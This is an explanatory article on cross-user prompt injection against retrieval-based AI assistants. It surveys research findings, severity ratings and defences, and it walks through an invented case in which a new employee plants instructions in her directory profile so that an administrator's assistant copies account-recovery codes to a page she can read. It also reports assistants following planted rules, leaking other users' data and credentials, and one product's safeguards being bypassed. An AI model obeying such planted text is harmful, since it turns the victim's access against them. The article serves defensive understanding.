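# Cross-user prompt injection through shared retrieval data

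## How an AI assistant reads shared records on a user's behalf

Cross-user prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants that draw on records several people can edit. One user writes instructions for the assistant into a shared record, such as a staff profile, a support ticket or a wiki page. Later, a second user, often someone with wider access, asks their own assistant a routine question. The assistant retrieves the record and follows the planted instructions using the second user's access rights. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the server. The attack uses the normal process by which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, obtains an organisation's data.

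### One request from start to finish

When a manager asks an assistant attached to the company directory to "summarise this week's new staff", the assistant works under the manager's sign-in. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works this way and can reach only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. Copilot can therefore reach very different files for a trainee than for a finance director, even though both use the same service.

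A language model doesn't contain an organisation's current records, such as who joined this week, so the software around it fetches the relevant records and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this step retrieval, and Microsoft calls it "grounding". Microsoft's Copilot takes the user's request, searches the organisation's data, adds what it finds to the request, and then sends the combined prompt to the model.

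Say the search finds six profiles. The software then assembles one long text that opens with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), which might set the tone of the answers and list the available actions. The manager's request comes next, followed by the six profiles, each with a name, a job title, a start date and a paragraph of free text written by the new employee. All of this goes into the model's context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while producing a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory.

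From that text, the model may write the summary or produce a tool call, a short structured message that names an action and its details, such as opening a particular file or sending a message to a particular address. The surrounding software reads the call, performs the action with the manager's permissions and adds the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text. According to Anthropic, nearly everything from earlier turns carries forward into later ones, so a profile that came in at the start is normally still in the window when the model produces its fifth tool call. Each file the software opens also adds more text, possibly by yet another author.

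### Lookup and similarity search

Planted text has no effect until the software retrieves it. What the planter (the user who writes the malicious instructions) needs in order to get it retrieved depends on how the software searches.

The request about new staff probably triggers an exact lookup that returns every profile with a start date in this week. The wording of the free-text paragraph doesn't affect whether a profile is returned. Someone planting an injection needs only a record that the query will match and a field in it that they can edit, and a new employee filling in their own profile has both. The same applies when a support agent opens a ticket by number or a colleague opens a document by name.

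Similarity search is harder to get into. Here the software uses an embedding model, a program that turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It embeds the stored passages in advance and embeds each question as it arrives. Then it scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, most often by cosine similarity:

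sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the software returns the *k* highest-scoring passages, where *k* is often as small as five. It returns a planted passage only when fewer than *k* others score higher, so that passage competes with every honest document on the same subject.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how much that competition matters. They added one malicious passage per test question to 11 public document collections, the largest holding 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it was among the top five results. A passage containing only the malicious instruction never was. When they put a short run of words fitted to the expected question in front of the instruction, the passage reached the top five almost every time on most collections and typically more than 80% of the time on the harder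 ones. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the planted passage sometimes missed the top five when many legitimate documents were highly relevant to the question.

The study's attacker knew the target question and had access to the system's embedding model, advantages a real attacker may lack. Text fitted to one embedding model worked unevenly with others, and in one pairing the system retrieved it only 10% of the time.

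Many systems also rank by shared keywords, alone or in combination with similarity. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) wrote malicious pages around known questions. These pages ranked in the top ten in 94% of cases under BM25, a standard keyword formula, and in 92% under a hybrid ranking. A simple version, which copies most of a relevant document and appends the instruction, still reached the top ten in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the ranking method. This suggests an even simpler route in a workplace, where a planter could write a useful wiki page on claiming travel expenses and include the instruction in it. Retrieval would then select the page because it is relevant.

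Zhou and colleagues distinguish between an injection reaching the context window and an injection taking control of the model. In a follow-up, they showed malicious pages to two small models in 104 cases and could not confirm that the model carried out the planted task in any of them. Success rates vary widely with the model and the wording.

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for skipping retrieval, for instance by placing the malicious text in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. The criticism is fair for a search across millions of documents but much weaker for a staff directory or a ticket queue, where the "idealised" set-up is roughly how people use the product.

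### Why instructions and data have no firm boundary

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to many databases. A careless website builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended value early and add a command of their own, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database determines what the command is before it uses the text, so nothing in the text can become a command.

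A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, but a language model does not. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this difference in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, and it does this in the same way whoever wrote the text. He would prefer developers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that outsiders can trick into using that authority for them.

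The model also doesn't separate instructions from documents when it first converts text into vectors. It replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table that has one row per token. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, the row is the same whether the token sits in an instruction or in a document. The word "send" therefore starts out as the same vector in the operator's system prompt and in a new employee's profile. The model has to work out from context which one to act on, which it learned to do from examples.

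The layers that follow mix the vectors together. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write out the mixing step, called attention, for a position *c* whose value helps to determine what the model does next:

*h*(*c*) = Σ over trusted positions *j* of *α*(*c*,*j*) *W* *h*(*j*) + Σ over untrusted positions *j* of *α*(*c*,*j*) *W* *h*(*j*)

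Here *h*(*j*) is the vector at position *j* from the layer below, *α*(*c*,*j*) is the weight position *c* gives it, and *W* is a matrix fixed in training. The equation is written as two sums, but the model computes a single total, and no component of the result records which part came from the manager and which from a stranger's profile.

Developers try to separate retrieved records from instructions by wrapping the records in delimiters, attaching role labels such as "system" and "user", and adding warnings that the enclosed text is only data. These measures help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary". Such labels are tokens in the same sequence as the records, and Pant and colleagues note that an attacker can forge them.

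Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no model of this design can ever guarantee perfect protection from within. One step of the argument concerns how well anything inside the model could recover who wrote a piece of text from its vector. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 1 if they never overlap, which makes the error zero, and 0 if they are indistinguishable, which makes the answer a coin toss. For the starting vectors overlap is certain, since instructions and documents share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers, where the model has already worked in the context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. The assumption is reasonable given how often attacks succeed, though it leaves that part of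 the proof resting on experience. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee. It is compatible with a model that fails very rarely, and it does not apply where separate software outside the model decides which actions may go ahead.

Zverev and colleagues tried to build the missing tag for data into the model's input. Their method, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every token that comes from data, so "send" in a profile and "send" in an instruction start with different vectors. They tested it by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and scored models on following it in the first and ignoring it in the second. Across several open models, the rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over versions that had only delimiters and an explanatory prompt. It also made prompt injections succeed less often, but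 did not stop them. The method requires the software to know which tokens are data, as it does with records from a staff directory. However, the model still has to be trained to treat rotated vectors as data, whereas a database running a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands without any training.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and CWE-1427

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input box, typically to get past the operator's rules or extract the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score applications. A candidate, who never uses the recruiter's system directly, hides a line in their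 CV asking the model to approve it for interview.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, they observed, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that a third party could steer a model someone else was using by placing text where the model was likely to retrieve it, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. For example, the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. They also classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud and self-spreading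 messages, and anticipated personal assistants that would read a malicious email, gather private data and send it out.

Those products have changed greatly since, but the concept still applies. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake and colleagues when they describe indirect injection as instructions in untrusted content that influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content".

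Prompt injection has also been listed since November 2024 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of flaws in software and hardware design. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the catalogue, and security teams use it to label the causes of the vulnerabilities they find. The October 2026 edition holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Prompt injection appears as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives.

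MITRE files the entry under command injection, an awkward fit, since that category covers attackers who insert special characters into a command, which the programmer must neutralise. In its January 2026 text, MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, whereas David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. For records like staff profiles, David C is surely right. The code in MITRE's example is safe once it checks that the input looks like a catalogue number. A similar check would work for a start date, but not for a paragraph in which new employees introduce themselves, because it has no set format.

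MITRE also cautions analysts that indirect injection may belong under a different weakness if the real fault is that the product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted. Analysts are still working out how to use the label. In early December 2026, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing from CIRCL, Luxembourg's national incident response centre, showed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One of them, a fault in how IBM's i operating system calls a program library, has no apparent connection to language models.

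## What makes a prompt injection cross-user

A label such as CWE-1427 tells analysts that a product mixed outside text with its own instructions. It leaves out who wrote the text and whose access rights the assistant then used, and those are the facts that make an injection cross-user. Four conditions define the class:

1. The planter may write to a shared store, meaning a body of records that several users write to and assistants read from.
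2. The victim's assistant reads what the planter wrote.
3. The assistant acts with the victim's rights.
4. The victim's rights include something that the planter's rights do not.

The person who plants the text edits their own profile or adds to a wiki page, as the system's owners intended, so there is no break-in to detect. If the assistant reads the planted text but ignores it, the attempt fails but is still cross-user.

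*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) studied almost exactly this threat. It gave AI agents finance, law and consulting tasks in simulated offices, each with 115 to 328 files as well as email, chat and a calendar. The attacker was a colleague or collaborator who could create files in folders shared with the victim. The study included only goals that the attacker could not reach alone. One was to obtain a confidential valuation that did not exist until the victim's agent calculated it, so an attacker may want the results of the assistant's work as well as stored files.

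The study also measured both how often an agent read the planted text and how often the attack succeeded. When the text was planted in advance in files, emails, chats and calendar entries, 12 models read it in 89% of runs on average, and the attack succeeded in 23%. GPT-6 Astra read it in 80% of runs and never acted on it, while GLM 5.3 Flash read it in 97% and acted on it in 67%. Each model had only 30 runs of this type. The attacker also knew a few keywords from the victim's request, which helped in choosing file names.

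### The privilege gap

What the attack can gain is the difference between two sets:

*G* = Acc(victim) − Acc(planter)

Acc(*u*) is the set of things that user *u* may read or do. The minus sign means set subtraction, so the privilege gap *G* contains everything the victim may read or do that the planter may not.

Suppose Priya, a trainee, and Tom, a payroll manager, can both edit a page of team notes. Priya plants an instruction in the page, and Tom later asks his assistant to summarise it.

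| Right | Priya | Tom | In the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit team-notes.docx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read holiday-rota.xlsx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit Priya's own profile | Yes | No | No |
| Read salaries-2026.xlsx | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read redundancy-plan.docx | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email from Tom's address | No | Yes | Yes |

Priya gains nothing if Tom's assistant opens the holiday rota, because she can open it herself. She would gain from access to the salary file and the redundancy plan, and from being able to write to people as Tom. The order of subtraction matters, because if Tom attacked Priya's assistant, he could gain only the right to edit her profile and, if the table listed it, her email address.

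*G* is an upper limit on what the planter can gain. An assistant that can read files but has no tool for sending email can't send email as Tom. If *T* is the set of actions that the assistant's tools allow, the reachable part of the gap is (Acc(victim) ∩ *T*) − Acc(planter). Priya also gains nothing from having the salary file read into Tom's context window until its contents reach her.

Software companies already rate reports of prompt injection in a similar way. In its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim must click something. Microsoft treats an injection that only changes what the model writes as a content issue and assesses it separately. According to SecurityWeek, Google's reward programme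 for AI flaws covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Neither company's wording depends on whether the attacker is a colleague or a stranger.

### Five neighbouring attacks

Someone who types malicious instructions into their own session has no gap in access to exploit, because the attacker and the victim are the same user. They may extract the system prompt, which Microsoft's table lists as out of scope, but they can't open a file they couldn't open before.

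OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* illustrates the usual case, in which an outsider puts text in a web page. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also came from an outsider and began with an email. An outsider is allowed to read and do almost nothing inside the organisation, so the gap between their access and the victim's covers nearly everything the victim has. However, an outsider has no account, and therefore no right to edit internal records or read them afterwards.

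An organisation can treat all outside mail as suspect, but it would be odd to treat its own staff directory that way. A colleague can also collect stolen data without it leaving the organisation. Yang and colleagues found that agents often refused to email secrets out or put them in an external link, but placed passphrases in shared folders and task details in calendar events, where unauthorised colleagues could see them. The agents seem to have treated sharing within the organisation as a normal part of the job.

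Microsoft (2026) uses "cross-prompt injection attack" (XPIA) for hidden instructions in documents, emails or web pages. The term covers attacks by outsiders as well as colleagues, so an XPIA need not be cross-user.

Planted text can also do harm without giving the assistant instructions. *Are You Sure?* (2026) put a false developer guide into a coding assistant's knowledge base, and the assistant then recommended a malicious software package whose name resembled that of a genuine one. Search systems readily retrieve such text. *MutMem* (2026) added five false passages for each of 100 questions, to be ranked against about a hundred candidate passages per question. With the defence switched off, false passages reached the top five results for 94 of the questions.

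False facts may even be the easier attack. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted material in an agent's stored files, memory and application data, ended the session, and then gave a new session an innocent request. Across five models, false facts had the intended effect in 74% of cases, compared with 36% for attempts to widen or redirect the agent's actions.

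Prompt injection can be hard to distinguish from poisoned information. If a wiki page gives the wrong bank details for a supplier and Tom asks his assistant to pay that supplier, the money goes to the wrong account even though the page contains no instructions. This is poisoned information rather than prompt injection, because Tom asked for a payment and the assistant used his permissions as he intended. The distinction is useful to defenders because a filter that looks for instructions would not catch the page.

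Xie and colleagues compare delayed injection to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. In that attack, a site saves text from one user and later delivers it to another user's browser, which runs part of it as code. In both attacks, the harm can come weeks after the text is planted, and the attacker need not be present when it does. As with SQL injection, though, the remedy for planted code doesn't work on planted English sentences.

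One published case falls between the two. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, by the security researcher ferreiraklet, describes a business dashboard with a built-in assistant. A missing ownership check let any customer overwrite another customer's business name, and the researcher put code into one. When the victim asked an everyday question, the model repeated the name in its answer, and the chat page rendered it as live web content. The code then sent the attacker a token that gave access to the victim's account for up to 30 days. This was cross-site scripting delivered through an assistant, because the model only repeated a name, without following any planted instruction, and the attacker had no right to edit that record. It is still as serious as most injections. Microsoft rates scripting in online services Critical if it can steal session tokens without any action by the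 victim, and Low if victims must enter the script themselves.

Planted code can also run on the assistant's side. In some of the *APEX-Harm* tests, the attacker replaced a helper script that the victim had asked the agent to run. These attacks succeeded in 81% to 84% of runs on average, and in 80% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which had ignored every planted text. Because the victim did ask for the script to be run, a model that is good at detecting unauthorised instructions may still fail to detect the attack.

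Finally, data can pass between accounts because a system fails to keep them apart. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users in one memory. When an agent searched that memory, it retrieved another person's login for 84.7% of the apps its task required. The agents rarely used these logins. In a harsher test, the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and presented someone else's as the user's. Each of seven agents then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. In a separate comparison, writing the owner's name into each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

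That experiment involved no attacker, and the remedy is to separate data that should never have been combined. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, MemLeak, in which pooled retrieval returned other users' entries. Splitting the store by user blocked the leak, and so did checking who owned each entry. Neither measure would help Tom, because he is entitled to read the team notes, and hiding Priya's contributions from him would defeat the purpose of sharing them.

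The two faults can occur together. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports a finding by the security company Check Point in which a planted instruction made a victim's session carry out a hidden task. The session then passed the result to another account through code-execution environments that were supposed to be isolated.

### MURMUR and cross-user poisoning

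The most similar attack is one in which the planter speaks openly to an assistant that other people also use. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) calls this cross-user poisoning. It considers an assistant in a group chat or team channel, where the conversation history is the shared store. One member gives the assistant a rule for everybody, such as adding a certain link to all reminders. When another member later asks for a reminder, it includes the link.

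The attacker in the study is an ordinary user who can send a limited number of messages but can't see inside the model or edit or delete the history. The attack succeeds if, in some later turn *W* that serves an innocent user, the assistant's sequence of tool calls Π(*W*) matches *S*, the sequence of actions the attacker chose.

Patlan and colleagues built three test environments from existing benchmarks. Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, Workspace has 40 tasks with email, calendars and files, and Slack has 21 team-messaging tasks. Together they have 14 attack goals, which gives 495 combinations of task and attack. A language model simulated the users. Some airline tasks needed two users, such as a customer who had forgotten the booking number and a companion who knew it. Each simulated user saw only their own group's messages, while the assistant saw all the users' messages and the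 results of all earlier tool calls.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first two numeric columns are averages over the three environments, with and without Protect AI's filter, which screens incoming text for injections. The other columns compare ordinary indirect injection with cross-user poisoning that has the same objectives.

| Model | Poisoning, no filter | Poisoning, with filter | Workspace: ordinary / poisoning | Slack: ordinary / poisoning |
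|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4 | 43.3 | 0.0 / 45 | 1.9 / 82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0 | 30.7 | 0.4 / 40 | 3.8 / 46 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8 | 6.8 | 1.7 / 6 | 1.9 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9 | 56.3 | 0.0 / 77 | 1.0 / 98 |

Claude Sonnet 4 followed nearly every instruction in the Slack conversation but almost none in documents. Patlan and colleagues attribute this difference to developers having trained the models to ignore instructions in retrieved data. A group assistant, however, has to take instructions from every member, so a filter that blocked all instructions from users would make it useless.

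The explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The poisoned messages were written as a notice from a system administrator and included invented lines in which the assistant seemed to have already agreed. The ordinary injections used standard wording from AgentDojo, a benchmark that developers had known about since 2024. Some of the difference between 1% and 98% probably comes from the more forceful wording, and the study doesn't separate that from the proposed cause.

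With five tasks running at once, the attacker's rule compromised at least one in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of Airline sessions and 86% of Workspace sessions. In most of those sessions, it affected four or all five tasks, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages.

The researchers also attacked two real products from accounts they controlled. Continua, an assistant for group chats, put an attacker's link into another user's reminder after the researchers' prompts bypassed its safeguards. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, keeps one memory across platforms. A message planted on Discord led it to redirect a transfer that someone later requested on X. That transfer ran on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no real value.

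As a defence, Patlan and colleagues had a small model assign each user to a task group when that user first contacted the assistant. When serving that user, the assistant was then given only that group's history. Attack success fell to zero in all three environments. For GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% in Airline, apparently because sorting errors hid messages that the assistant needed. In Workspace it rose slightly, from 72.0% to 75.1%. The defence blocks attacks only while attacker and victim are in different groups. It does little to protect shared records, since Priya's notes reach Tom's assistant because they concern his request.

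Newer models have superseded all four that the study tested, so its success rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the underlying difficulty has persisted. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the interfaces it tested still had no separate roles for different users, so everyone's requests had to go into a single "user" role with names attached. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out requests correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping protected information from unauthorised users fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Those tests involved conflicting requests and false claims of authority rather than planted rules, so their results can't replace MURMUR's figures.

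Cross-user poisoning meets the four conditions if the assistant uses each member's own rights when it serves them. But the attacker there is a member of a group chat, who is entitled to instruct the assistant, unlike someone filling in a staff profile. Planted records should therefore be easier to defend against, because a legitimate profile doesn't need to contain instructions for the reader's assistant.

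### Hard cases

The condition on rights requires only that the victim have some right the attacker lacks, regardless of seniority. For example, two solicitors of the same rank in one firm may each be barred from the other's client files. Acc(A) − Acc(B) then contains A's client files and Acc(B) − Acc(A) contains B's, so each can attack the other through a shared precedent library. Almost any two colleagues meet this condition, since nearly everyone has a private mailbox and can send messages in their own name.

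Support tickets from customers are harder to classify. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI attacks, lists a June 2025 demonstration by the security company Cato Networks on Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. An external user submits a ticket containing instructions, and an employee's AI tool later processes it with internal access. The customer is outside the company but meets the definition as a user of the help desk who can create tickets and usually read the replies. The assistant could put stolen data in one of those replies. Someone who submits an anonymous contact form has no account and can't read any replies, so that case belongs with emails from strangers.

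Some assistants run under a service account, which belongs to the software and has the same rights whoever is asking. Strictly, such an assistant does not meet the condition that it acts with the victim's rights. But if a colleague's question causes it to read the planted record, the attack is otherwise the same, so it is reasonable to count it as a variant with the gap Acc(service account) − Acc(planter). This gap is often wider than the standard one because a shared service account needs enough access to serve all its users. ServiceNow's Now Assist fits the standard definition because its agents could act with the rights of the user who started them.

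If the agent uses a service account, an attacker may not need to plant a record or wait for a victim to ask a question. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers told a payment agent directly that they were a different customer. The agent disclosed data from another account in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more. This is a direct injection combined with a failure to keep accounts separate, even though another customer is harmed.

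Planted text can also spread beyond the store where the planter put it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) concerns personal assistants that have private memories and no direct contact with each other. One assistant reads a poisoned document, keeps the instructions in its memory and copies them into a document it writes, which a second user's assistant then reads. The planter may have had no right to edit that second document, but the planted text got there through the first victim's write access. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) compares the spread from weaker to more powerful agents with lateral movement, in which an intruder works from one computer in a network to the next. Each step still fits the definition if the first victim counts as an unwitting planter of the second injection.

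A planter may since have left the company. Their account is closed, so they can no longer write anything, but their text is still in the wiki. The definition covers this case if we judge the right to write at the time of planting and the privilege gap at the time the assistant acts. By then the planter has no rights, so the gap has grown to include everything the victim is allowed to do.

Time alone is unlikely to make the text harmless. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in agents' long-term memory files and scheduled-task lists, then ran five further rounds in fresh sessions. The five models showed no steady decline in how often they acted on the instructions. GPT-5.4 stored the malicious memory in only 8.3% of attempts, but acted on it at the same 8.3% rate in every round. When the researchers told three of the models that they could inspect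 and edit these files, none removed or corrected an entry in the later sessions. The files belonged to a single agent rather than a group of colleagues, but the instructions persisted because the files didn't change, and the same would be true of a wiki page that nobody edits.

After leaving, the planter can no longer open the team notes to collect a salary file that Tom's assistant has copied there. But an instruction to send the file to an outside address, or to delete it, doesn't depend on the planter's old account.

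## A poisoned profile and an administrator's files, step by step

In this invented example, Mallory joins a company of 400 people as a sales assistant and fills in the "about me" field of her directory profile. Most of what she writes is a normal introduction, but she also asks any AI assistant working for an administrator to open a file called account-recovery.docx and copy its first page into the notes on her onboarding page.

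The file holds codes for resetting staff accounts. Only administrators can open it, but Mallory has seen its name in a help-desk message. She can read her onboarding page, a checklist for new employees, and administrators can edit it.

Five weeks later Ruth, an IT administrator, asks her assistant to summarise everyone who joined in the past two months. The assistant can search the directory, open files and edit onboarding pages, all under Ruth's sign-in.

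| What happens | Under whose identity | Permission check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory saves her "about me" text | Mallory | May Mallory edit her own profile? | Pass |
| Ruth asks for a summary of recent joiners | Ruth | May Ruth use the assistant? | Pass |
| The software fetches nine profiles, including Mallory's | Ruth | May Ruth read these profiles? | Pass |
| The model reads the profiles and produces a tool call for the recovery file | Ruth | None runs | – |
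| The software opens the file and adds its text to the context window | Ruth | May Ruth read this file? | Pass |
| At the model's request, the software copies the first page into Mallory's onboarding notes | Ruth | May Ruth edit this page? | Pass |
| The assistant gives Ruth her summary | Ruth | May Ruth see this conversation? | Pass |
| Mallory opens her onboarding page and reads the codes | Mallory | May Mallory read this page? | Pass |

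Ruth gets nine short paragraphs. The one about Mallory gives her job, her start date and her earlier work in retail, and doesn't mention the file or the onboarding page. Each check passes because it only compares a person's rights with an action, and Ruth has the right to do everything the assistant did. No check runs when the model treats a sentence in Mallory's profile as a request from Ruth.

The example assumes that the model follows the planted text, which, as the *APEX-Harm* results showed, depends heavily on the model.

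*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a similar attack that starts with an email. Bob sends Alice a harmless-looking message with hidden instructions, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches Alice's data, finds confidential revenue figures for a project and puts them in the draft, which then goes to Bob. Alice can see the figures before the draft is sent, but Ruth sees only a summary of new staff, so she is less likely to notice the attack.

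### Changing one element at a time

According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), the search must return the poisoned text, and the text must then cause the output the attacker wants. Meeting these two conditions is enough for an attacker who wants a wrong answer. Mallory wants a file, so she also needs an assistant that can open the file and an exfiltration path, meaning any route by which data the assistant has read reaches whoever planted the text.

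If Ruth's assistant had no tool for opening files, Mallory couldn't get the recovery codes, but she might still get private details about the other eight new employees. An administrator's view of a profile can include fields that ordinary staff don't see, such as home addresses, and those would already be in the context window when the model reads Mallory's text.

If the assistant can open files but has no way to put text where Mallory will see it, the recovery codes enter the context window but never reach Mallory, and the attack fails. This requires closing every exfiltration path, and some are easy to miss. Removing the assistant's email tool, for example, wouldn't help Alice if she sends the reply to Bob herself.

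Ruth's employer could also require her to approve each tool call. She would then see a request to open the account-recovery file while waiting for a summary of new staff. She might find that odd and refuse, which would stop the attack. But if she has already approved several harmless requests, she might approve this one without reading it, and the attack would continue.

If Ruth asks for Daniel's start date and the software looks him up by name, it returns only Daniel's profile, so the model never reads Mallory's text. This protects Ruth for that request, but the text is still in Mallory's profile the next time any administrator reviews new joiners.

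None of these changes makes a permission check fail, but one does fail if another sales assistant, rather than Ruth, asks for the summary. The model may read the same profile and produce the same tool call, but the software refuses to open the file because that person has no right to read it. This is why Mallory's text addresses only assistants that work for administrators.

The security company DTEX describes a scenario with the same dependencies in *Top Strategies to Detect and Prevent AI Agent Prompt Injection Risks*. A human resources team uses AI agents to collect candidates' LinkedIn profiles and email a report every Friday. One profile contains a hidden request for the server's password file, and the reporting agent emails the file to the attacker. That agent has email access to send the report and access to the server's files to write it. It also treats whatever the profile-collecting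 agent passes on as trustworthy.

DTEX constructed this case to illustrate the risk, and the person who plants the injection is an outsider. DTEX says the scenario relies on an agent with broad access to internal systems, outside data that nobody validates properly, and loose control of email and file permissions. It says these conditions match set-ups it has seen recently, but doesn't say how many. DTEX sells monitoring software for the problem. The agent reads the profiles on a weekly schedule without anyone asking a question, which removes a step from Mallory's chain.

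### When a search returns a profile nobody named

Ruth's request for recent joiners was certain to return Mallory's profile, because the software looked up start dates. A similarity search can also return it for a question unrelated to Mallory or new staff. Suppose the company's search covers profiles and documents and returns the five highest-scoring passages (*k* = 5), the default in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Mallory truthfully writes in her "about me" text that she has used payroll software. The scores below are invented.

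| Passage | "Who knows payroll software?" | "How much parental leave do we offer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's profile (payroll analyst) | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Guide to the payroll system | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Mallory's profile | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Aisha's profile (accountant) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Finance team page | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Minutes of a budget meeting | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Staff handbook, benefits chapter | 0.41 | 0.79 |
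| Parental leave policy | 0.29 | 0.86 |

Mallory's profile ranks third for the payroll question, so the software returns it. Any score above 0.63, the fifth-best score among the other passages, would have been enough. For the question about parental leave, the profile ranks last, so the software doesn't return it.

The results for the second question are easier to get into than they look, because only two passages are about parental leave and the search returns five anyway. The fifth is from budget minutes that scored 0.30. If Mallory's profile had mentioned returning to work after having a child, it might have scored 0.40 and come third. A minimum score would stop this, but the company hasn't set one. Such a shortage of relevant passages may be common, since *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* found that most of its test questions had no more than five relevant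 unpoisoned passages.

In both cases, the system retrieves the profile because of its genuine content. A profile containing only the planted request would probably score low on both questions, as bare instructions did in the tests by Chang and colleagues.

Mallory doesn't know what administrators will ask, but she may not need to know much. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a question an attacker has to guess. For each of 162 fairly long scientific questions, they added five planted documents containing a few words chosen at random from the question. The search combined keywords with an older method of comparing meanings. With two words, about a fifth of the usable words in the question, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions. With four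 words, this rose to 89.5%.

Short questions are easier to target. In a second collection, where questions averaged about 2.5 usable words, two words were enough in 84.8% of cases. Searches for colleagues tend to be short too. Microsoft's *Copilot Search Helps You Discover People* (2026) describes a feature that finds people for broad queries such as "Project leadership" and "Artificial Intelligence". A planter could appear in such a search by listing common skills.

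These percentages probably overstate Mallory's chances, because she has one profile rather than five documents and may have to reach the top five rather than the top ten. The number of documents may matter less than expected. When the planted text contained the whole question, a single document reached the top ten for every question in the first collection and 88.9% of questions in the second, compared with 100% and 91.0% for five documents. Sung and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for partial guesses, and they measured only retrieval.

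Adding an instruction to a relevant document barely affected whether the search retrieved it. With a modern embedding model, planted documents that repeated the question reached the top ten every time in both collections. After the researchers appended text from a prompt-injection benchmark, the rate stayed at 100% in one collection and fell to 98.8% in the other.

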